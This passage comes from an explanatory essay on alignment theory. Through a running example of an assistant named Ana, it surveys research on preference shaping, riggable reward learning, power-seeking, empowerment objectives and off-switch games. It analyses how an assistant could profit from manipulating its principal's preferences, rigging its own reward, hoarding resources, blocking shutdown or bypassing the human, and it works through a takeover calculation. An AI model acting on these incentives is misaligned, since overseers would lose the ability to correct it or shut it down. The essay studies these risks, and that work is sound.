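These results show that a shared reward can give an assistant a reason to learn the goal without ensuring that it does. PPO had the same incentive as AssistanceZero, but AssistanceZero succeeded because its designers explicitly trained it to predict the goal. It also needed a realistic model of human builders, which the team made by combining imitation of recorded players with planning. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that language models could be trained in a similar way, with a conversation as the game and the user's task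 as the hidden goal, but they leave this to future work. A house plan is an unusually convenient goal because it stays the same throughout the game and the assistant can't change it.

### Mistaking a means for an end

Even a truthful answer can mislead an assistant. Ana may say she wants a trip to the mountains only because she expects them to be quiet. If the assistant concludes that she values mountains for their own sake, it may book a crowded ski resort.

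*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that small mistakes of this kind can have large effects. Its example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward *M*. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. It can reach the terminal goal only from there, and afterwards it returns to the common state, which takes a long time to leave.

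Let *M* be 100, and let each attempt to leave the common state succeed with probability 0.01. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the agent has learned the right rewards, except that it assigns 5 to the instrumental goal because people seemed to like being there. It then calculates that staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, while completing cycles earns about 1.03. The agent stays there forever, and the human gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

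Common methods of reward learning can lead an agent to treat something people want as a means as if they wanted it for its own sake. In these methods, people choose between short sequences of behaviour, and are assumed to compare only the rewards within each sequence. But people also consider where a sequence leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and the comparisons cover single steps connecting all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward of each state equals its long-run value, up to a constant. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

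The theorem about small mistakes covers only the three-state example, and the paper describes its definition of mixing up reward and value as probably too strict for real settings. The theorem is still a warning for anyone who hopes to produce a shared utility function by learning, because an agent that treats its principal's means as ends does not share her utility function, even if it has predicted all her choices correctly.

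### Learning a preference and shaping it

Suppose the assistant can also show Ana pictures of the seaside, which makes her prefer the sea with probability 0.95 without reducing the payoff. It then books the seaside without asking. By her new preference, this yields 9.5, which is better than the 9 from asking. By her old preference, the booking is right only half the time and yields 5, the same as guessing.

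| Plan | By her old preference | By her new preference |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then book | 9 | 9 |
| Show pictures, then book the seaside | 5 | 9.5 |

An assistant that maximises utility by the new preference will show the pictures, and one that keeps to the old preference will ask.

Instrumental control incentives do not distinguish learning Ana's preference from shaping it. Suppose the assistant decides whether to ask Ana, show her pictures or do neither. It later books by a fixed rule: what Ana says, or the seaside if she has said nothing. One path runs from the decision through her answer and the booking to utility, and another runs from the decision through her preference to utility. By the graphical criterion, both the answer and the preference therefore admit an instrumental control incentive.

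The two control incentives are also similar in size. If no pictures are available, the best plan is to ask, which yields a utility of 9. If the assistant asked but received no answer, it would book the seaside for 5 − 1 = 4, where 1 is the utility lost by asking. Its influence on the answer is therefore worth 5. If pictures are available and the new preference counts, the best plan is to show them, which yields 9.5. If Ana's preference stayed as it would have been without the pictures, the same booking would yield 5, so the influence on her preference is worth 4.5. Neither the presence of a control incentive nor its size distinguishes asking Ana what she prefers from changing her preference.

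In this example, it works better to look at what the booking responds to. If the assistant asks Ana, its booking depends on what she wanted at the start, whereas if it shows her the pictures, it books the seaside whatever she wanted. But an assistant that showed the pictures only to people who wanted the mountains would also be responding to their original preferences, so even a response incentive on those preferences does not rule out the assistant changing them.

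Learning theory often avoids the problem by assuming that past interactions do not affect the principal's preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant who play many rounds to approach at least 63 per cent of the reward of the best pair of policies. The principal's preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits to learning if preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they do when an assistant shows pictures.

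### When an agent can steer its own learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. It defines a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given everything the agent has done and seen. The average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected reward function. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected value of this average.

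A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent merely infers those facts. In symbols, for every history *h* and reward function *R*,

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where μ ranges over the possible environments. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but they cannot affect which μ is the true one.

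In the main example, a child asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The child gets a reward of 10 for succeeding as a banker and 1 for succeeding as a doctor. If the parents are certain to agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. But if the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child then asks its mother, even if doing so reduces its reward by 1, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. Yet this penalty makes asking her worse both for a future banker and for a future doctor.

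A riggable learning process can also give an agent a reason not to ask. In a small simulation of the example, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that had asked neither gave the two careers equal weight. It learned to avoid the parents and go straight for the banker's money, which gave it a reward of 4.9 by its own calculation. Under the correct reward function it got −0.1, while an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process got 0.9.

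An agent can still manipulate some learning processes that it cannot rig. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose colour depends on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead of its own. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a win by white, so the process is not riggable. The program still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

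An agent that uses Bayes' rule to learn a fixed fact cannot expect to move its own estimate in a chosen direction. Let θ be the fact, *a* the agent's action and *o* what it then observes. Then

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,P(\theta \mid o, a) = P(\theta \mid a) = P(\theta).$$

The left-hand side is the average of the agent's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. The first equality is a law of probability, and the second holds because the action cannot affect θ.

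Suppose Ana's answers are right 80 per cent of the time. After asking, the assistant's probability that she prefers the seaside is either 0.8 or 0.2. These are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. The assistant gains because either answer lets it make a better booking. By contrast, if θ is her preference at the time of the trip, showing her the pictures raises the probability that θ is the seaside from 0.5 to 0.95 before she says anything, so the second equality fails.

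This protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. Suppose Ana happens to see the pictures before the assistant asks, and the assistant wrongly treats her answer as evidence of what she wanted all along. It had no reason to show her the pictures, but it will still draw the wrong conclusion from her answer.

Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write down in an hour has a reason to write its own. If it must maximise the one that person would have written had the agent never been turned on, it gains nothing by interfering. Ana's assistant would likewise aim for the holiday she would have wanted without the pictures, which makes asking the best plan again.

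Designers must specify such a goal precisely in advance, which is difficult. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. If Ana can correct how her assistant interprets her wishes, the assistant may gain by influencing her corrections.

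## Acquiring resources and power on the principal's behalf

While Ana's assistant was unsure which of two holidays she wanted, a refundable booking would work for either one. Money is useful for almost anything she might want, so an assistant that shares her utility function has a reason to acquire it even before it knows what she will want.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some means make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples include money, computing power and information, all of which give an agent more power to bring about what it wants.

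### Counting the goals that favour power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis for Markov decision processes. These are worlds with a finite number of states, in which the present state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state. The power of a state *s* is the average, over many possible reward functions *R*, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

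$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that the agent can obtain from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can no longer affect that reward. The fraction in front turns the sum over time into an average per step.

Suppose Ana's clinic receives a grant, and a supplier offers a freezer today only. The assistant can buy the freezer, or bank the money and choose next month between hiring a nurse and renting a second room. Each purchase is final. If the reward of each end state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, buying the freezer leaves one possible future and gives a power of 1/2. Banking the money lets the assistant pick the better of two futures, which gives a power of 2/3. With *n* end states to choose from,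 the power is *n*/(*n* + 1), so a tenth option adds less than 0.01.

These averages depend on how one draws the rewards. Turner and colleagues avoid this by taking any reward function and counting all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. For an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run, only the end state matters here. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six cases:

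| Freezer | Nurse | Room | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | buy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | buy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | bank |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | bank |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | bank |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | bank |

Banking is best in four cases and buying in two because of a symmetry. Swapping the rewards of the freezer and the nurse turns each case where buying is best into a different case where banking is best, so banking is best at least as often as buying. Banking is also best in the remaining cases, where the room has the highest reward. The theorems extend this argument to any choice between two actions where the futures available after one include a relabelled copy of those available after the other. Shutdown usually leaves a single future, so avoiding it is also best under most reward functions.

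Ana's utility function is one row of the table. As with control incentives, the result still applies to the assistant when it shares her function, but the theorem doesn't show that her particular function favours power. If her doses keep spoiling, her function is one of the first two rows, and she and the assistant both want the freezer today. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

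A move that increases power can still be suboptimal for most reward functions. In one example, an agent can go to a state with a power of 3/4, from which it can reach three end states, or to a state with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of them. Going to the second state is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions, because the first is a detour unless the third end state is the best.

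An average over possible utility functions is useful to an assistant that is still learning Ana's function, but not to one that already knows it. Suppose the assistant thinks that the freezer, the nurse and the room are equally likely to be what she needs, that the right purchase is worth 10 and the others nothing, and that it will learn the answer by next month. Buying the freezer is then worth 3.3 on average, and banking the money is worth 6.7. The 6.7 is an average of attainable values, as in the definition of power, but it uses the assistant's beliefs about Ana instead of an arbitrary distribution. An assistance game can therefore strengthen the incentive to gather power while the assistant is uncertain. Learning can weaken that incentive, because an assistant that knows Ana needs the freezer buys it.

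The theorems apply to optimal agents that can see the whole state of a finite world. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, but they note that trained systems are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### How much the thesis predicts

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much. He drops the assumption that agents collect rewards at every step and considers an agent that moves through a decision tree towards a final outcome. Its power at any point depends on the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can bring about from there.

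In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more. An agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely than not to choose the position with the larger set of lotteries. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position, and will accept a small risk to reach it. More money might extend the set in this way if it raised the chances of success at whatever the agent tried.

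Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank the options in every such choice and still predict what most agents will do. His proof holds for any number of outcomes above two. For example, suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

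| Agent | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We cannot predict which position an agent will choose unless we know which kind it is.

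Tarsney himself limits this objection. Nearly every agent, whatever its utilities, would find near-absolute power attractive, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. So the thesis predicts more if future AI systems have a good chance of such power than if they operate among many rivals of similar strength. Another possible reply is that the objection applies to observers who know nothing about the agent's goals. If the agent shares Ana's utility function, and we know roughly what she wants, we can calculate which position gives her higher expected utility without having to rank the two by power.

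Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs agents that want power so much that they would accept this result. He makes three objections to the use of Turner and colleagues' theorems for that purpose:

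- The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. They don't show that an agent would disempower humanity to avoid it, and seeking power in their sense is compatible with a selfless wish to benefit people.
- The count depends on how one draws the states. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, the same argument would predict that most agents choose to enter the network. If a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much alike, counting states was a poor guide in the first place.
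- An agent acts on its own values, however many rearrangements of them would favour something else. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. The reverse preference is equally simple to write down, but that does not make it likely that he could have had it.

The second objection is hard to answer, because a count of states cannot forecast behaviour if redrawing the same situation reverses the result.

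The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers the best reply to the rest of Thorstad's case. He agrees that an agent with some incentive to seek power won't necessarily do so. Its choice depends on how its best plan for seizing power compares with its best alternative, given how much it values success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and how bad failure would be. Suppose an agent values success at 12, failure at −40 and honest work at 10, and the lying and stealing needed to seize power subtract 5. With an even chance of success, seizing power is worth 6 − 20 − 5 = −19, so the agent stays honest. But if it could take over very easily and by many routes, it could ignore the risk of failure and choose a route it didn't mind. Seizing power would then be worth 12, compared with 10 for honest work, so even a weak preference for power would be enough. Carlsmith considers such an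 easy takeover worryingly plausible for a superintelligent agent, but thinks that people should try to avoid creating the conditions for it and may well succeed.

Thorstad also relies on language models having good sense. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said no and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, because Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated rankings of outcomes were not reflected in their work.

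If an agent shares Ana's utility function, all the numbers in Carlsmith's comparison are hers. If she would hate to see a neighbour cheated, so would the assistant. But the function may not include all her scruples. Tarsney notes that an agent might have preferences about its own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power, as well as about outcomes. If Ana refuses to lie on principle, and the shared function measures only how many people get vaccinated, the assistant shares her goal but not her objection to lying.

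### Two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) tested how an AI's power relates to a human's when their goals are more or less alike. In their experiments, a simulated human and a simulated AI move between cells on small grids. For each reward function, the human first learns its best policy without a capable AI present. The AI then learns its best policy against the human's fixed policy. Each agent's power at a given pair of positions is the value it can expect from there, averaged over many pairs of reward functions.

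The experimenters varied alignment by changing how they drew these pairs. The human and AI always had the same reward function at one extreme and independent functions at the other. For cases in between, the experimenters drew an identical pair with some probability and an independent pair otherwise, which made that probability equal to the correlation between the rewards.

On an open 3 × 3 grid, the human and the AI had exactly the same power at every pair of positions when their goals were identical. When their goals were independent, the correlation between their powers was about −0.5, so positions that gave one more power tended to give the other less. This correlation stayed negative until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

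The agreement is perfect because both agents receive the same reward at the same moment, so every position must be worth the same to both. The experiment could therefore illustrate what a shared reward function implies, but could not have refuted it. More surprisingly, the human's power was 0.9206 when the AI had the central cell and the human a corner, and 0.9139 when they changed places, so by their shared reward function, it was slightly better for the AI to have the freedom to move.

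In a larger maze with 31 open cells, the experimenters studied only independent goals. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could occupy the same cell. The correlations between the agents' powers were as follows:

| Agents | May share a cell | May not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When two short-sighted agents could not share a cell, both did better by keeping apart, which brought their interests a little closer. The far-sighted AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This was because being able to block the human's way was useful for enough of the AI's possible goals, not because the AI was hostile to the human.

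Harris and simonsdsuo describe their evidence as anecdotal. Their model assumes that the AI knows the human's policy perfectly, so the experiments provide little evidence about two agents who have the same goal but are unsure of each other. Correlation is also a crude measure of alignment. An AI could agree with a human about almost every state but give its highest reward to the state she likes least, and it would then steer towards that state. The result for identical goals therefore may not hold for goals that are only nearly identical.

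### Power in the agent's hands and in the principal's

If an AI assistant can use freedom of movement better than its principal, it may also use money better. Suppose a donation would pay for 100 vaccinations if the assistant managed it and 90 if its principal, Ana, did. By their shared utility function, the assistant should keep control of the money. But who should hold the money depends on more than these two numbers, and whether the assistant should also make the final decision is a separate question.

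One reason to give Ana the money is that the assistant may be wrong. Let *e* be the probability that it has misread the district's needs and would do damage equal to losing 200 vaccinations, where Ana would notice the mistake in time. Keeping the money is then worth

$$100(1-e) - 200e = 100 - 300e,$$

which is more than 90 only if *e* is below 1/30. An assistant that estimates *e* correctly will hand over the money when the risk is higher. An assistant that wrongly takes *e* to be zero will keep it, with the best of intentions.

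The risk of theft is another reason to require Ana's signature on large payments. A thief who obtains the assistant's passwords gains everything it controls without taking on its utility function, but still can't make large payments without her signature. The assistant shares Ana's interest in preventing theft, so it will want this safeguard if it judges the danger correctly.

The assistant's developer might also release a new version that handles Ana's wishes differently but keeps access to the same accounts, so power that is safe with the current version may not be safe with a later one. Tarsney's results assume that agents are certain their utilities will stay the same, and an assistant that expects updates cannot be certain of that.

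Whether the assistant or Ana holds the power may matter little to third parties. Tarsney points out that one person's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when people want different things and will not defer, one person's power limits another's. A neighbouring clinic that competes for the same donors is in the same position as the human with independent goals in the maze. If the assistant passes the money to Ana, the clinic has someone to complain to but has still lost its donors.

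The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an aligned AI system helps people both to acquire resources and to remain in effective control of them. On this view, the assistant may raise any amount of money for the clinic, provided that Ana understands what it holds and can redirect it. In the example, her control means 10 fewer vaccinations when the assistant is right and 290 more when it is wrong. The case for her control depends on how often she would catch a real mistake, and it weakens if the assistant's work becomes too complicated for her to check.

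### Human power as the objective

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes building the preference for human control into the robot's objective. The robot increases people's ability to attain whatever goals they might have, rather than maximising anyone's utility or trying to learn what people actually want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a newer, four-step version of the objective from a list of axioms.

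1. For each person *h* and possible goal *g*, the robot estimates $C_h^g$, the probability that the person would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a discount for delay.
2. It combines these numbers into the person's individual power, measured in bits: $I_h = \log_2 \sum_g (C_h^g)^{\zeta}$, with ζ > 1.
3. It combines the power of different people: $P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$, with ξ > 0.
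4. It combines present and future power, giving less weight to later times: $L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\big)^{\rho}$, with η and ρ positive.

The robot then chooses actions that lead to a higher *L* more often, but it doesn't always choose the highest, in case the formulas leave out something important about power.

A person who can reach any one of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. The exponent ζ, applied to each probability, gives more weight to reliable outcomes. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses, which cover four outcomes at probability 1/2 each, gives log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits.

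The third step protects people with little power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, so that *P* = −log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and *P* falls below 0 however much power the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

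The robot can hold resources under this objective, but they count only insofar as they help people attain their goals. Since $C_h^g$ depends on what the robot would do, money in its account adds to Ana's power if it would spend the money as she asks. The robot therefore gains by making binding promises about how it will respond to her. This is close to what Christiano means by effective control.

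In a small test in the 2025 paper, a simulated human wants to reach a cell behind a locked door, and the robot does not know which cell that is. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce useful help without knowledge of the goal, but the test showed this only in a tiny world with one person, where every open cell counted as a possible goal.

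Heitzig and Potham also identify less welcome incentives. A robot that does research for people might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do. It might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make them cooperate less well. It would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also withhold things that people could use to harm themselves. Errors in the robot's model of human behaviour or in the list of possible goals could lead it to believe that it is empowering people when it is not. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to search the whole approach for failures.

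A more basic difficulty is that the objective gives the same weight to goals Ana has and goals she will never have. The robot would offer her a sure choice among eight holidays that bore her, which is worth 3 bits, rather than a sure choice between two that she would love, which is worth 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they are more likely to have. But if the robot became certain that Ana had a single goal, her power would reduce to ζ log₂ $C_h^g$, which is highest when that goal is most likely to come about. The robot would then have the same reason as an assistant with her utility function to keep any money it could spend better than she could.

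## Staying in operation

An assistant can hold or spend money for its principal only while it is running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The assistant can have an incentive to stay on even without a survival instinct. In the clinic model, the monthly average falls from 73.5 vaccinations to 60 when the assistant is off. If Ana is about to switch it off, and it can block the switch with no other consequences, blocking it keeps the average 13.5 vaccinations a month higher.

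That figure assumes that nothing replaces the assistant. If an exact copy takes over the same day, the average stays at 73.5 and the assistant has no reason to prevent the change. Suppose instead that a new version would average 76.5, but Ana must manage without any assistant for a month during the installation. There would be 13.5 fewer vaccinations in that month and 3 more in every later one, so the change increases the total if the new version runs for more than four and a half months. An assistant with Ana's utility function then wants her to replace it. It would want her not to if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that the new version cared about something else.

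The figure also does not account for Ana's reasons for reaching for the switch. The manufacturer might have just recalled a vaccine that the assistant is about to send out. Even if the assistant has not heard of the recall, it has reason to let her use the switch, as long as she seldom reaches for it without good cause.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is a simple model of this last case. A robot can take an action whose utility to a human is *U*, which she knows but the robot does not. The robot can act at once and bypass her (for example, by disabling the off switch), tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off for a utility of 0. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) puts the robot's uncertainty into the standard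 form of game theory by letting Nature draw *U* before the robot moves.

Suppose Ana's assistant plans to move next week's appointments to a cheaper hall, and the plan is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2.

| Assistant's move | Plan worth +4 | Plan worth −2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for Ana | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Waiting is best because Ana stops the plan only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait by comparing waiting with the better of the other two moves:

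$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Here Δ = 2 − 1 = 1. They prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information. Ana's choice reveals whether the plan is good, and an assistant that could find this out for itself before acting would also get 2.

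The result depends on treating the human as someone who decides. If the robot instead models her as a chance event that lets the plan through half the time, regardless of its merits, then waiting is worth only 0.5 and acting at once is better. An assistant should avoid being shut down by chance events such as lightning strikes, but it has reason to let a well-informed principal stop it.

### What the result assumes

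The incentive to wait shrinks as the assistant grows more confident. If it thinks the plan is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 3.94 and waiting is worth 3.96. If Ana makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 3.96 − 3.98*e*, so bypassing her is better if she errs more than about 0.5 per cent of the time. When the two values of *U* were equally likely, waiting was better as long as she erred less than a third of the time.

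Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To represent this, the paper has the human let an action through with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$. She is perfectly rational when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. With β = 2, Ana would let the good plan through 88 per cent of the time and the bad one 27 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be worth 1.49, still better than acting. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

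$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

*C* is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess, and π′ is the rate at which her willingness to let an action through rises with *U*. The first term is what the robot gains because overrides are more common when its guess is wrong, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides came at random.

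The argument also assumes that asking for feedback does not reduce utility. If interrupting Ana reduces utility by *c*, the assistant in the table should wait only if *c* is below 1, and the confident assistant only if *c* is below 0.02. The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

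An assistant can serve its principal worse if its developer makes it more doubtful than the evidence warrants in order to keep it deferential. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.99, but the developer makes the assistant use 0.5, and interrupting Ana reduces utility by 0.5. The assistant then waits, which yields an average of 3.46, although acting would have yielded 3.94. In the paper's simulations, where the robot sees only a noisy signal of what a customer wants, customers did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess doubt did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

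A robot that knows the human's utility function exactly can still be uncertain about facts, and a fact it doesn't know may make its plan disastrous. The game assumes that the human knows any such fact, but in practice the robot will often know facts that she doesn't.

### When the assistant has private information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant, but still assume that she is rational and that asking for her feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. The state of the world is random, and the human and the AI each observe part of it. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off, as before. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. The paper looks for the pairs of policies that maximize the expected payoff.

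In the paper's main example, the File Deletion Game, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code from another program. The code works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

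| Her version | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, whereas legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one. If the assistant always waits, the human must decide based only on her version. She refuses the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and accepts it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is 1.

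For legacy code, both of these answers are wrong, because she refuses it where it would earn 3 and accepts it where it would lose 1. The assistant therefore does better to run legacy code without asking, which earns 1 on average. It should wait for her answer only when it has modern code, which earns 2.5 on average because she still refuses on version 1.0. Their average payoff across both kinds of code is 7/4. This is the only optimal policy pair, so an assistant that shares the human's utility function has reason to bypass her even though she is perfectly rational.

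Whether this should worry her depends on what bypassing means. In the model, disabling an off switch is the same move as running code that she has agreed in advance to let the assistant run. If she knew the payoffs, she would gladly give that permission. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, so a policy that maximises it can still be undesirable. An agent with exactly her utility function leaves nothing out, by definition, but she may have no way to check that the agent has that function.

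Deference is easier to justify when one party knows everything the other does. The assistant's observations are redundant if they give it no information about the state that the human's observations don't give her. Garber and colleagues prove that in this case there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits. If the human's observations are redundant instead, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. The better-informed party can decide alone because the other could not correct any of its mistakes. The original off-switch game is the special case in which only the human has private information. Its result holds even if she doesn't know everything, as long as she knows whatever the assistant knows.

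### Better informed, but consulted less

These two results suggest that an assistant will defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that this is false with a variant that has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Her version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best to wait for both types of code. The human refuses on version 1.0 or 1.1, which she can't tell apart, and accepts on 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1.

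Giving her better information can make the assistant consult her less. Suppose she can now see the full version number. If the assistant still waited for both types, she would refuse only on version 1.0, and the payoff would be 7/6. The assistant does better by running type A at once and waiting only for type B. The code then runs in every case except the one with a payoff of -5, which raises the overall payoff to 4/3.

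In these games, the assistant's waiting lets the human decide and also gives her information about what the assistant has seen. If she knows that it waits only when it has type B, she can infer its type when it waits. When her own information changes, the most useful thing for the assistant to tell her can also change, and it may have to wait in fewer cases to convey it.

This is only part of the explanation. In the last example, she would give the same answers if she drew no conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues prove that their surprising results also hold for a human who draws no such conclusion. Experiments on games suggest that many people reason this simply when they cannot coordinate beforehand. The more general explanation is that new information lets the pair separate good cases from bad ones in ways it couldn't before. The best of these may require the assistant to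 wait more often or less often. In some games, an assistant even waits less when it has less information itself.

### Adding messages

If waiting is partly a way of passing on information, then letting the assistant and the human talk may change how much the assistant waits. In the File Deletion Game, when the assistant can say which type of code it has, the human makes the right choice in all four cases, so the payoff rises to 2. The payoff is also 2 if the human says which version she has and the assistant decides. Garber and colleagues prove in general that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, and that it never needs to defer if the human can communicate everything she has observed.

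With a limited number of messages, talking can reduce deference. Suppose there are three versions and three types of code, with all nine combinations equally likely and these invented payoffs:

| Her version | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +5 | +2 |
| 2 | +5 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 | −1 |

Without messages, the assistant should always wait. The human accepts on versions 1 and 2, and the payoffs of the nine combinations total 10. If the assistant ran type C without asking, the total would be 9.

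Suppose the assistant can send one of two messages before it acts. Its best plan is to use one for type A and the other for type B, so that the principal accepts each only where it earns 5. If type C shared a message with one of them, the total would be 12. Running type C without asking raises the total to 13, so the assistant now waits for only two of the three types. A third message would raise the total to 14 and let the assistant wait for all three types again.

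Garber and colleagues prove that, however many messages the assistant has available, there is a game in which adding one more takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. A designer therefore cannot rely on extra messages to make the assistant wait. Extra messages never lower the best achievable payoff, so an assistant that maximises the shared utility has no reason to give them up in order to be more deferential.

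### How hard is the shutdown problem?

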